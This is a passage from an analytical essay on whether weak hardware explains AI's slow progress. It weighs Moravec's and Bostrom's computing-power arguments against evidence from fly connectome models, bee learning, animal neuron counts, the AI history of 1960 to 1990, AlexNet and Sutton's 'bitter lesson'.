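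Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built the fly brain model that most later work starts from, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). In it, each spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between the two neurons, and a neuron fires when its voltage passes a threshold. The team took every value from earlier research except one, the strength of a single synapse. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, also became active. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations.

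Shiu and colleagues then tested the model's predictions on living flies, using light to switch particular neurons on or off. Of 164 predictions, 91 per cent were right. But 106 of them concerned whether a given type of neuron would make the fly extend its proboscis, and only 14 types did, so predicting "no" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106. On the other 58 predictions, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent. Still, some of the correct predictions were new. For example, the model correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons that researchers had thought caused attraction would suppress feeding.

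The model covers two reflexes, feeding and grooming the antennae, and has no body. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, applied the same equations to a map that includes the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. They connected the resulting network of 172,433 units to a simulated fly. Twenty simulated flies searched nine walled arenas containing 32 odour sources in total, and the average fly reached 30.25 of them. When the team rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of connections, the average fell to 5.8. A fly that wandered at random reached 2.2.

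The navigation depends a good deal on two rules that the team wrote by hand. One rule calculates the odour's direction from the difference between the fly's left and right sides, and the network mainly supplies a number for how attractive the odour is. In another arena with three odour sources, the team deleted the mushroom body, the part of an insect's brain that learns about smells, and the fly reached none of them. When the team replaced the missing output with a fixed number, the fly reached all three in every run. The rule therefore did the steering, using a sensible preference that the wiring normally provided. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show that the connectome computes the turn.

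Training also changed the simulated flies' behaviour, but at first the change did not depend on the odour. When a punishing signal accompanied an odour, the model weakened certain synapses in the mushroom body, and after six training episodes none of the 20 flies approached a source that all 20 had reached before. The punishing signal had the same effect without the odour. In the model, about two thirds of the mushroom body's main cells fired constantly, even without an odour, whereas only 5 to 10 per cent respond to an odour in a real fly. The learning became specific to the odour only after the team reduced the strength of one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its original value.

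Outside the body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose role in the animal was already known, and seven behaved as expected. Some of the others failed because a connectome leaves out features the pathways depend on. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, for example, could not drive the jumping muscle's motor neuron, since the real connection is partly electrical and the map records only chemical synapses. The models also omit the background activity of a living brain and the chemicals that change how a circuit works from moment to moment.

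A simulated fly that walks is weaker evidence than it appears. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the leg circuits of two real connectomes with randomly rewired versions. Many of the rewired networks produced a stronger rhythm than the real ones. The real wiring was better at making opposing muscles alternate. In one connectome it scored 0.31, and none of its rewired versions scored above 0.15. Guan and colleagues also cite work in which a roundworm's wiring drove realistic walking in a fly's body, because the researchers had trained the link between the two. The controller in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly's own wiring, but it too is trained to move the body. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), an ordinary artificial network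 has learned both to walk and to fly in such a body, so a trained controller evidently doesn't need a fly's wiring to move like a fly.

Much of the public missed these distinctions in 2026. In March the company Eon Systems presented what The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes as a complete brain emulation in a virtual body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* collects objections from critics, who asked how the brain model controlled the body without a nerve cord. After a new map of a male fly appeared, enthusiasts posted videos of fly brains playing computer games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the source code and found that most of the demonstrations he could check had no complete loop from sensation to movement. One demonstration's creator admitted that the fly's performance depended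 on heavy training on a single piece of music.

We can run a fly's wiring on cheap hardware, but this reproduces only a few of the fly's abilities. Insect-scale hardware is therefore not enough to produce an insect's behaviour, even when we have most of the circuit diagram. McCarthy's complaint that the ideas were missing applies here on a smaller scale, although part of what is missing is measurement.

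### What bees can learn

Moravec thought small nervous systems were inflexible. He wrote in 1998 that insects "seem to be hardwired from birth", with each neuron having a predetermined function, and pointed out that an insect's genome is large enough to specify all the connections. The fly map supports him for most of the brain, since cell types and strong connections are largely the same from fly to fly. The mushroom body is an exception, as one might expect of a part of the brain devoted to learning. Dorkenwald and colleagues note that its main cells vary greatly between flies and that some of their connections are close to random.

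Experiments on bees show that such a brain can learn an abstract rule and apply it to new stimuli. Giurfa, Zhang and colleagues (2001), in *The Concepts of 'Sameness' and 'Difference' in an Insect*, trained honeybees to fly through a Y-shaped maze. At the entrance a bee saw a sample, such as a blue disc. At the fork it had to choose between blue and yellow, and it found sugar water only behind the colour that matched the sample. After about 60 visits, the researchers replaced the colours with black-and-white stripes that ran in different directions. Although the bees had never had to match stripes, they chose the matching pattern in roughly 70 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Bees trained to match smells could also match colours, and others learned the reverse rule, to choose whatever differed from the sample.

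A simple mechanism may explain the bees' behavior without an abstract concept. In *Abstract Concept Learning in a Simple Neural Network Inspired by the Insect Brain* (2018), Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues simulated neurons that respond more weakly to something they have just encountered. Their network could learn to choose the match, or the mismatch, from the strength of its own response. This explanation makes little difference to premise 3, because a small network that transfers a rule to new materials has some flexibility whether or not it has a concept.

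In *Bumblebees Show Cognitive Flexibility by Improving on an Observed Complex Behavior* (2017), Loukola, Solvi and colleagues gave bumblebees a task very unlike ordinary foraging, in which they had to roll a small ball to the centre of a platform to get sugar water. Untrained bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls, the only one the researchers had not glued down. When the observers had their turn, with all three balls loose, they mostly rolled the nearest one, even when it was a different colour from the ball they had seen moved. They succeeded in almost every trial, while bees that had seen no demonstration succeeded in about a third. Copying the movement would have meant fetching the farthest ball, so the observers had learned something about the goal.

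*Bumblebees Socially Learn Behaviour Too Complex to Innovate Alone* (Bridges et al., 2024) describes the hardest of these tasks. To reach sugar water in a puzzle box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, for no reward, and then push a red tab. In colonies without a demonstrator, no bee opened the box in up to 24 days. The researchers trained some demonstrators by temporarily adding a reward for the first step, then paired them with 15 untrained bees. Five of these learned the whole sequence. Many people had thought that only humans could learn from others something they could not have invented themselves. However, the sample is small, and most of the untrained bees failed.

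These abilities don't fit well with how Moravec's forecasts rank animals. He expected the first general-purpose robots to have lizard-like minds of 5,000 MIPS and to be "unable to adapt to changing circumstances". The next robots would have mouse-like minds of 100,000 MIPS and learn from reward and punishment. At his rate of computing power per neuron, a bee learns this way with 1,000 MIPS.

#### Bees and the programs of the 1970s

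Bostrom's phrase "insect-level intelligence" doesn't describe the programs of the 1970s well, because they were above insects in some respects and far below them in others, and nobody could have placed them on a single scale. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec recalls that programs of that period drew inferences and played games at a modest human level, which no insect can do at all. The same computers needed hours for any serious analysis of an image. In 1980 the Stanford robot, which used cameras to map the obstacles in its path, took five hours to cover 30 metres. A bee processes what it sees while flying, and it can learn a new rule in a maze between trips.

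Moravec's explanation is that arithmetic takes very little computation and perception takes a great deal. A computer does arithmetic with as few switching operations as possible, while a person uses billions of neurons built for seeing and moving, and produces about one digit a second. Weak computers therefore seem more capable on tests that people find hard, such as logic and chess, than on tests that people find effortless. This is a good reason to expect weak hardware to hold back robots more than theorem provers. It also means that the ability a machine gets from a given number of operations per second depends on the task and on how well the machine suits it.

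As an intern at Open Philanthropy, Guille Costa tried to compare bees and machines directly on one task, learning to classify images from a few examples (*How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?*, 2021). He took experiments in which bees learned to tell categories of pictures apart, and compared their accuracy with that of neural networks that had been trained on large collections of images and then had to recognise new categories from a handful of cases. He also compared the computation each network needed to run with an estimate for the bee's brain. After many approximations, he concluded that the networks could match the bees with about a thousand times less computation.

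The comparison favours the networks because they only had to classify images, while the bee's brain also had to fly, navigate and keep the animal alive. Unlike the bees, the networks had also trained on a great many labelled pictures before the test. The pictures and procedures differed too. Most importantly, the result relies on a figure for the bee's computing power, and the conversions in the table above differ by far more than a factor of a thousand. Costa's result is some evidence that engineers can do one of an animal's tasks with less computation than its whole brain performs. Whether they could reproduce all of a bee's abilities with that little computation remains open.

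### Larger brains and the whale objection

If computing power set the level of intelligence, animals with more neurons than humans should be at least as intelligent. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform soup and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. Azevedo and colleagues (2009) used this method to find about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, 16 billion of them in the cortex. In *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported 257 billion for an African elephant, three times the human total. Nearly 98 per cent of those neurons are in the cerebellum, perhaps because an elephant has to control a trunk, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex.

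Counting only neurons in the cortex would account for elephants, which have far fewer of them than humans, but not for long-finned pilot whales, which have about twice as many as humans. *Quantitative Relationships in Delphinid Neocortex* (Mortensen et al., 2014) reports an estimate of 37.2 billion cortical neurons in this whale, based on thin sections examined under a microscope. The counting methods differ, but hardly by enough to reverse the order.

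Ravens and other members of the crow family rival apes in several tests of reasoning. A raven's brain weighs only about 15 grams, but it contains about 2.2 billion neurons, according to *Birds Have Primate-Like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (2016) by Olkowicz and colleagues. About 1.2 billion of them are in the pallium, the region of a bird's brain that corresponds most closely to the cortex.

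| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex or pallium |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | no figure in the study | 37.2 billion |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Honeybee | about 1 million | no cortex |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 | no cortex |

The estimate for a raven also depends on the conversion used. The bird's brain has about 1 per cent of the mass of a human brain but 2.5 per cent as many neurons, so its estimated computing power is a million MIPS by volume and 2.2 million by neuron count. This difference is modest compared with the fly's. On either estimate, a raven has far less computing power than an elephant, though nobody would call the elephant fifty or a hundred times more intelligent.

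Bostrom himself raised the objection that whales and dolphins have larger cortices than humans but lack human-level language and abstract understanding. He concluded that a large cortex is not sufficient for human intelligence, but replied that a very simple difference in design might explain the gap. For instance, humans might have an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships, while whales might lack it because such knowledge is of no use in the sea. He thought it more likely that the human cortex has structural features that other animals lack, but he expected these to result from changes in a few basic parameters. He argued that the human line outstripped the other apes too quickly for evolution to have built much detailed content into the brain.

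Bostrom cited an experiment in a divided pool as evidence that dolphins have no abstract language. One dolphin learned to work a mechanism that released fish on both sides of a net. The experimenters then moved it across the net and put a second dolphin beside the mechanism. If the first could explain the trick, the second should have found it sooner, but on average it took just as long. Bostrom called this an elegant proof, but that overstates the result, because the dolphins might have had nothing to gain from explaining, or might communicate in a way that does not extend to machinery. We also know little about what whales use their cortex for, and much of it may serve hearing and echolocation. The objection depends only on the weaker, safe claim that no whale does science or holds a conversation with abstract content.

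Bostrom's reply addresses a worry about software. If only a few parameters separate a whale's mind from a human one, engineers who can build the first have little left to discover before they can build the second. But a small change can still be hard to find. A programmer may spend weeks looking for a single wrong digit that ruins a program. Large brains had existed in several lineages for millions of years before one of those lineages developed language.

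The reply also has a drawback that Bostrom did not mention. If a small change in design can make the difference between a pilot whale and a person, then design matters a great deal at a fixed size, and we can infer little about a machine's intelligence from its operations per second alone. A machine with as much computing power as a human brain might have only the abilities of a whale. This is mainly a problem for premise 6, that the right software will follow soon after the hardware.

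Premise 3 claims an upper limit, so whales and elephants, which are less capable than their brain size would allow, cannot refute it. Bees and ravens are more relevant, but they don't refute it either. The premise compares machines with nervous systems of equal power, so its standard has to be the most capable animal of each size, and bees and ravens raise that standard. A 1,000-MIPS computer that learned matching rules, rolled balls and copied two-step puzzles would only be as flexible as a bee. Animals do seem to have a loose limit, since no insect has nearly the range of a raven and no raven has the range of a human. For machines, the limit is still a conjecture based on animals, and its height depends on a conversion between neurons and instructions that can vary by a factor of 100,000 for a single fly.

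## Whether weak hardware explains the AI failures of 1960 to 1990

Moravec held that AI researchers' computers were hardly faster in 1990 than in 1960, so three decades of disappointing results show only what programs could do at about 1 MIPS. His claim about speed is fairly easy to check, but it is much harder to establish that faster computers would have prevented the failures.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

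The few AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day. One was the IBM 704, which Moravec says provided "a good fraction of a MIPS" and cost about as much as a supercomputer in 1998. The American government hoped for large returns, such as automatic translation from Russian, but by 1960 the first translation and reasoning programs had disappointed it. Officials kept funding AI at a moderate level because the Soviet satellite Sputnik had made them fear another technological surprise. Military support then fell sharply around the end of the Vietnam war. As budgets shrank, AI groups bought cheaper machines of about the same speed.

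| Period | Typical AI computer | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a supercomputer of 1998 | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

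Moravec says computing power in general grew a hundred-thousandfold over the same thirty years. The prices in his own history suggest an improvement nearer to ten-thousandfold before adjusting for inflation, but either figure is far larger than the change in the speed of AI computers. After 1990 their speed rose quickly, to 30 MIPS by 1994 (1995 in an earlier passage by Moravec that Bostrom quotes) and 500 MIPS by 1998.

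The list of typical machines appears sound. Most American researchers used the PDP-10, and the Edinburgh group was pressing to buy one, according to the introduction to an online edition of the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a British review of AI research.

Researchers could in principle have had more power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls calculating in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers within about ten years, for a few billion dollars. The machine would have performed 10^12 operations per second, which was then his estimate of the brain's power. Nobody paid for such a machine, so hardware was weak partly for lack of money. Moravec thought it was also because some researchers kept to small machines out of habit and felt that 1 MIPS ought to be enough.

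### What faster computers made possible

Moravec's best evidence that slow computers were the obstacle comes from computer vision. He listed what a program could do at each computer speed while keeping up with images from a camera.

| Speed | Visual task | Moravec's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background | Thirty years of vision research |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles and early self-driving vans |
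| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features such as roads | Long trips by Navlab |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings | Stereo vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that locate parts in a bin |

The figure of 10,000 MIPS is extrapolated from the bin-picking programs, which took about an hour at 10 MIPS and would finish in under four seconds on a computer a thousand times faster. A researcher with a 10-MIPS computer could discover how to find parts in a bin, but could not build a useful robot that did it. Discovery was slow too, because a thousand test runs of an hour each would occupy the computer for six weeks.

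Moravec estimated that a computer needs 10^9 instructions to do what a human retina does in a second. A PDP-10, running at 1 MIPS, would have taken nearly 17 minutes, and the retina performs only the first stage of vision. Without a way to process images in far fewer instructions, a robot with such a computer could not have driven safely among moving objects, however well it reasoned.

Programs that read text also improved as computers got faster. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, and they relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated the speech recognition system Sphinx II in 1992 on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. The system could transcribe continuous speech from any English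 speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words.

In his 1972 survey for the British review, the mathematician James Lighthill judged handwriting recognition "completely out of reach", but by the 1990s the Post Office was using it to sort mail. Lighthill also thought that programs could learn to recognise words from new speakers only if the vocabulary was as small as the ten digits.

The timing fits Moravec's explanation, but speed was not the only thing that had changed. Memory had also grown, and Sphinx II used statistical tables that its builders had trained on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. A 1972 computer as fast as a 1992 one would still have needed the recordings and the statistical method. The evidence shows that these programs needed more computing power, but not how much they would have improved with that alone.

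### Hanson's objections and Moravec's replies

In his 1998 commentary, Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to limit progress in AI. If it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up progress by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest one that any AI researcher could use, Moravec had to show that this machine had also stayed at about 1 MIPS. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, which had thousands of small processors, before 1990.

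Moravec replied that a few laboratories did have powerful computers but got little use out of them. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, the speed of two of his desktop workstations. Real supercomputers were mostly used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, though manufacturers lent a few to favoured fields such as chess. His answer about the hardware is good, but it relies largely on his own experience.

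Moravec calculated that giving all the equipment to 1 per cent of the AI sites would have made each one's computers a hundred times more powerful. He thought this would have put them only about seven years ahead, since computing power was doubling yearly, and he expected the political reaction to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that this would still be progress by Moravec's own reasoning, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each remaining researcher with ten times as much.

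Moravec then conceded that if someone suddenly gave a few researchers 10^14 operations per second, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". He maintained that computing power was the bottleneck under the conditions of the time, and explained why with a simple model. Suppose human-level AI needs 10^8 MIPS, an ordinary research computer starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. If a funder gives 1,000 researchers ordinary machines, they will have enough power in year 20, because the machines must become a million times more powerful, which takes 20 doublings. If the funder instead supports only ten researchers and gives each a machine that costs a hundred times as much, they will have enough in year 14.

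But those ten people would have had only 140 working years between them, compared with 20,000 for the larger group. Moravec doubted they could make all the necessary discoveries, because discoveries depend on trial, error and luck. In his model, therefore, hardware determines the date only if the ideas are ready by then. He assumed they would be, because evolution had produced human intelligence in a limited number of trials and engineers had already repeated much of its work.

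Hanson replied that a complete model would also have to include how many trials were needed and how the rate of successful trials depended on people and machines. He added that if adding more workers never made each one less productive, the best plan would be to stop AI research now and hire millions of researchers once the hardware became cheap enough. Nobody recommends this, presumably because work on slow machines contributes something.

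#### Fields that lacked knowledge

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples, which came from chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. He said that many AI researchers had avoided these fields precisely because they seemed to need so much computing power. These researchers chose problems they thought depended on how much knowledge a program contained, and they explained their slow progress by the amount of knowledge people would have to write down. If they were right, faster computers would have helped them little, and Moravec's fields are a biased sample.

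Moravec answered that AI researchers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious part of thought. He thought most intelligence was unconscious and needed trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would supply that knowledge, Moravec did not answer directly, but he accepted that larger systems would need much more experiment and data gathering. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for this work.

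Another commentator in the same exchange, Wlodzislaw Duch, cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s. Its planners had emphasised how many logical inferences their computers would make each second, but Duch wrote that "not much came out of it". He considered speed necessary but wanted equal attention given to how an intelligent machine should represent time, space and common sense. The project's outcome is consistent with Moravec's view that logical inference was the wrong thing to speed up and that the machines of the time were in any case millions of times too slow.

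### Explanations from missing ideas

McCarthy wrote in 2007 that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, referring to machines comparable to the PDP-10. He had supervised Moravec at Stanford, and Moravec remembers him joking there that AI needed the theoretical breakthroughs of two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Arthur Jensen, a researcher on human intelligence, had suggested that all normal people have the same intellectual mechanisms and differ only in quantities, which McCarthy took to be speed and memory. McCarthy left open whether this was true of people, but he thought computers had ample speed and memory and only the mechanisms that programmers understood. This could explain why programs had some abilities that children develop in their teens but lacked others that two-year-olds have. McCarthy concluded that whenever people outperform a computer, or a computer needs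 a great deal of calculation to match them, its programmers do not understand how to do the task efficiently.

That conclusion assumes that an efficient method exists. For some tasks there may be none, and even with a complete understanding of vision, good vision might still take 10^12 operations per second. McCarthy gave no estimate of how many operations an intelligent program would need, and nobody has yet written the program he had in mind, so his claim that the old computers were adequate is no better supported than Moravec's claim that they were not.

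McCarthy's account is more convincing for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, written in the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood and recommended treatments. McCarthy says it did better than medical students and practising doctors, as long as users respected its limitations. The program represented bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not patients, doctors, hospitals, death or events in time. Running it a thousand times faster would not have added any of these. Someone had to work out how to represent such knowledge and then either enter it or find a way for the program to learn it.

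Bad research habits caused some of the field's troubles. McCarthy complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, his response to the British survey, that researchers would make a computer do something new and publish it without identifying the mechanism behind it. He also criticised colleagues who had promised too much for their general problem-solving schemes. He still thought AI had made moderate progress, probably faster than most social sciences and slower than many physical sciences. If he was right, Moravec's statement that AI "marked time" for thirty years is too strong.

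The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onward that human intelligence depends on bodily skill and on a sense of what matters in a situation, and that nobody could reduce these to explicit rules. If he was right, a faster computer running the same kind of program would fail in the same way. His argument fits the difficulties with common sense well, but it is much weaker against systems that learn from examples, because their builders do not have to state the rules.

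### Combinatorial explosion

Lighthill gave a mathematical reason to doubt that faster computers would help. He attributed many of AI's disappointments to the combinatorial explosion, the very rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. In theorem proving, he wrote, this growth quickly cancelled the advantage of more powerful computers. Britain's Science Research Council had asked him, as an outsider, to assess AI, and he spent two months reading and consulting researchers. His conclusions damaged confidence in British AI research for almost a decade.

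Suppose a program is searching for a sequence of steps that solves a problem, and it has ten options at each step. It must examine 10 sequences to look one step ahead, 100 to look two, and 10^n to look n. A computer that can examine a million sequences in the available time can look six steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can examine a billion and look nine steps ahead. Thirty years of progress in hardware, a ten-thousandfold to hundred-thousandfold gain, would add only four or five steps. Closing the hundred-million-fold gap that Moravec saw between early AI computers and the brain would add only eight.

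In general, if there are b options at each step, a computer k times faster can look ahead another log k / log b steps. Ideas matter so much for this kind of problem because they can reduce b. If a programmer finds a reliable way to discard all but three of the ten options, the slower computer can look 12 steps ahead instead of six. Faster hardware also becomes more valuable, since a thousandfold increase in speed now adds six steps instead of three.

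McCarthy objected that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. They used the word "heuristic" for any method that reduced it, such as a rule for discarding unpromising options. He admitted that some had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics. Lighthill regarded heuristics as stored human knowledge, so he thought their success showed how much of the intelligence came from the programmer.

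The combinatorial explosion is a strong objection to brute-force search but a weak one to Moravec's examples from perception, because detecting edges in an image with twice as many points takes only about twice as much work. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore process about a thousand times as many points in the same time. Lighthill himself listed limited computing power among the reasons why robots worked only in toy worlds, such as a table with coloured blocks. He also called the computer time needed to tell everyday objects apart "most discouraging".

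Even theorem proving eventually benefited from faster machines. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture by Herbert Robbins that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Moravec reports that it ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years, if the memory had been large enough. A 1980 computer could in principle have found the proof, but no researcher would have waited that long without knowing whether the run would succeed.

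### AlexNet and the bitter lesson

A better test of the hardware explanation is to run an old idea on a much faster computer. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton came close to doing this in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that classified photographs far more accurately than its competitors. Its main ingredients, the convolutional network and backpropagation, dated from the 1980s. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors across the whole image. Backpropagation trains a network by calculating how much each parameter contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly.

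Nobody could have made AlexNet work in 1980, however well they understood it. Training it took five to six days on two graphics chips, each theoretically capable of more than 10^12 FLOP/s. Even if the chips achieved only a tenth of that speed, training took about 10^17 FLOP, which would have taken thousands of years on a computer performing a million such operations per second. AlexNet also had about 60 million parameters, which take up roughly 240 megabytes, while a medium-sized computer of 1980 had one megabyte of memory.

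People had also mistaken the limits of the hardware for limits of the method. In 1998 Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly to larger ones. AlexNet, later trained with backpropagation, had about 650,000 neurons. Bostrom was arguing that AI would need learning rules closer to the brain's, so weak 1990s hardware may have misled even someone who blamed weak hardware for AI's earlier failures.

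However, AlexNet's success also depended on newer data and techniques. The network learned from more than a million labelled photographs in ImageNet, a collection that had existed only since 2009. One of the newer techniques temporarily switches off random units during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Faster hardware was necessary for AlexNet's success but not sufficient, since researchers given the same graphics chip in 1985 would still have lacked the photographs.

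#### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from such cases that the most effective methods over seventy years of AI research had been general ones that could use ever more computation, above all search and learning. Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and simpler methods with more computation overtook these programs.

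One of Sutton's examples was a speech recognition competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency. Some teams relied on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, and they lost to teams using statistical methods that did much more computation. Sutton gave similar examples from vision, chess and Go. In 1973 McCarthy thought that master-level chess would probably require programs to recognise general patterns of play, but the program that beat Kasparov relied mainly on massive search. In 2007 McCarthy said Go programs were weak because they lacked the human ability to divide a position into parts and analyse each one separately. The Go programs that later succeeded learned to evaluate positions by playing against themselves, and combined this with search.

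Sutton's account also suggests an answer to Hanson's question about fields that lacked knowledge. Sutton observed that researchers generally work as if the available computation were constant, which leaves adding human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. If Moravec's history is right, computation really was nearly constant for AI researchers from 1960 to 1990. They may have concluded that their programs lacked knowledge because knowledge was the only thing they could add. They could hardly have discovered that learning from vast amounts of data worked better, because they lacked the computing power to try it.

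This strengthens the hardware explanation but does not show that hardware was the only obstacle. Sutton writes that computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", so researchers also had to find methods that could use it. The winning methods needed more computation than an early AI laboratory had, but a still undiscovered method might have worked at 1 MIPS.

#### Replies to Sutton

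A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in an image, and a network that had to learn this would need vastly more computation. People also assembled and labelled the training data. Brooks gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. Its builders had not designed it to judge an object's true colour under different lighting, and it had not learned to do so from tens of millions of training images.

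Brooks was right that the successes required good design, and Sutton had acknowledged that vision networks include convolution and a few other built-in assumptions. They disagreed about how much such assumptions matter. Brooks's reply means that the progress in AI since 1990 came from designers' work as well as from greater computing power.

He also objected to the power that computation uses, estimating that the computers in a self-driving car draw 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and he warned that improvements in chips were slowing down. These are reasons to doubt that more computation will always be available, but they have little bearing on whether a lack of it held AI back before 1990.

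DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation and general methods have kept winning, but asks for what range of problems this holds. Sutton's examples are all successes, and most of them have a clear measure of performance, such as winning a game or transcribing the right word. They provide less evidence about tasks where nobody can tell the program whether it has done well.

### How much the failures count against AI

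Bostrom concluded from the hardware explanation that the stagnation of the 1970s and 1980s "goes no way towards showing that AI will forever remain unfeasible". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a degree of belief in response to evidence, can test this claim.

Suppose that before looking at the record, someone thinks it 50 per cent likely that human-level AI is feasible. If it is infeasible, failure between 1960 and 1990 was certain. If it is feasible, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the hardware of the period made failure certain anyway. Otherwise the hardware was adequate, and researchers had a 30 per cent chance of failing for some other reason. The probability of failure if AI is feasible is then

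0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65.

This is also the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if AI is feasible divided by its probability if AI is infeasible, because the second probability is 1. The new belief in feasibility is

(0.5 × 0.65) / (0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.325 / 0.825, or about 39 per cent.

The failures therefore count against AI, though not heavily. The result depends on how confident the person is in the hardware explanation:

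| Chance that hardware made failure certain | Likelihood ratio | Belief in feasibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 0.30 | 23 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 0.65 | 39 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 0.93 | 48 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 1.00 | 50 per cent |

With the other numbers fixed, the failures are evidence unless the hardware explanation is certain. Bostrom treated it as certain when he wrote that AI could not possibly have succeeded at that stage. His conclusion follows from that assumption, but McCarthy's disagreement is a good reason to have some doubt about the assumption.

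The figure of 30 per cent is also questionable, because it implies that researchers with adequate hardware would probably have achieved human-level AI by 1990. Only the boldest optimists of the period would have accepted that. If the necessary ideas were likely to take more than thirty years to find, the chance of failure on adequate hardware might be 80 per cent. The likelihood ratio would then rise to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and belief in feasibility would fall only to 47 per cent. The early failures are therefore only slightly stronger evidence against feasibility under McCarthy's explanation than under Moravec's, and a person who is unsure which of them was right can still treat the failures as weak evidence.

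## How far better algorithms can lower the hardware requirement

McCarthy believed that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough for general intelligence. He would be right if some undiscovered program could do with a million operations per second what a brain does with 10^14 or more. A program that works differently from the brain might need far less computing power, so measuring brains more accurately would not show whether he was right.

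For some tasks, computer scientists can prove a minimum amount of computation. A program that sorts a million names by comparing two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, however it is written. Such a proof requires an exact description of the task and the permitted steps. Nobody has described flexible general intelligence that exactly, so we can't calculate its minimum and instead have to judge how efficient the brain's evolved design is.

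There are good reasons to think the brain's way of computing is wasteful for a machine's purposes. A brain has to grow from a genome, survive damage and work with slow, noisy cells. It also uses much of its capacity for balance, digestion and other bodily functions that a machine built for science could do without. On the other hand, nerve tissue uses a lot of energy, so evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to remove computation that did nothing useful. Engineers also can't yet explain how a child learns so much from so few examples, and the brain's methods may be better than any they know.

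People often compare AI and brains with aeroplanes and birds. The comparison suggests that a machine might think without working as a brain does, but it gives no reason to expect that the machine would need less computing power than a brain. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and inventors achieved it with fixed wings and propellers. Aeroplanes now carry loads that no bird could lift, but an airliner also uses far more power than any bird. An aeroplane also does only part of what a bird does. It can't land on a twig, find its own fuel or repair its wings, so it resembles a chess program more than a general intelligence. The biggest difference is that engineers can use aerodynamics to calculate the power that a given wing needs to hold up a given weight, but there is no comparable theory of intelligence.

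### Deep Blue and later chess programs

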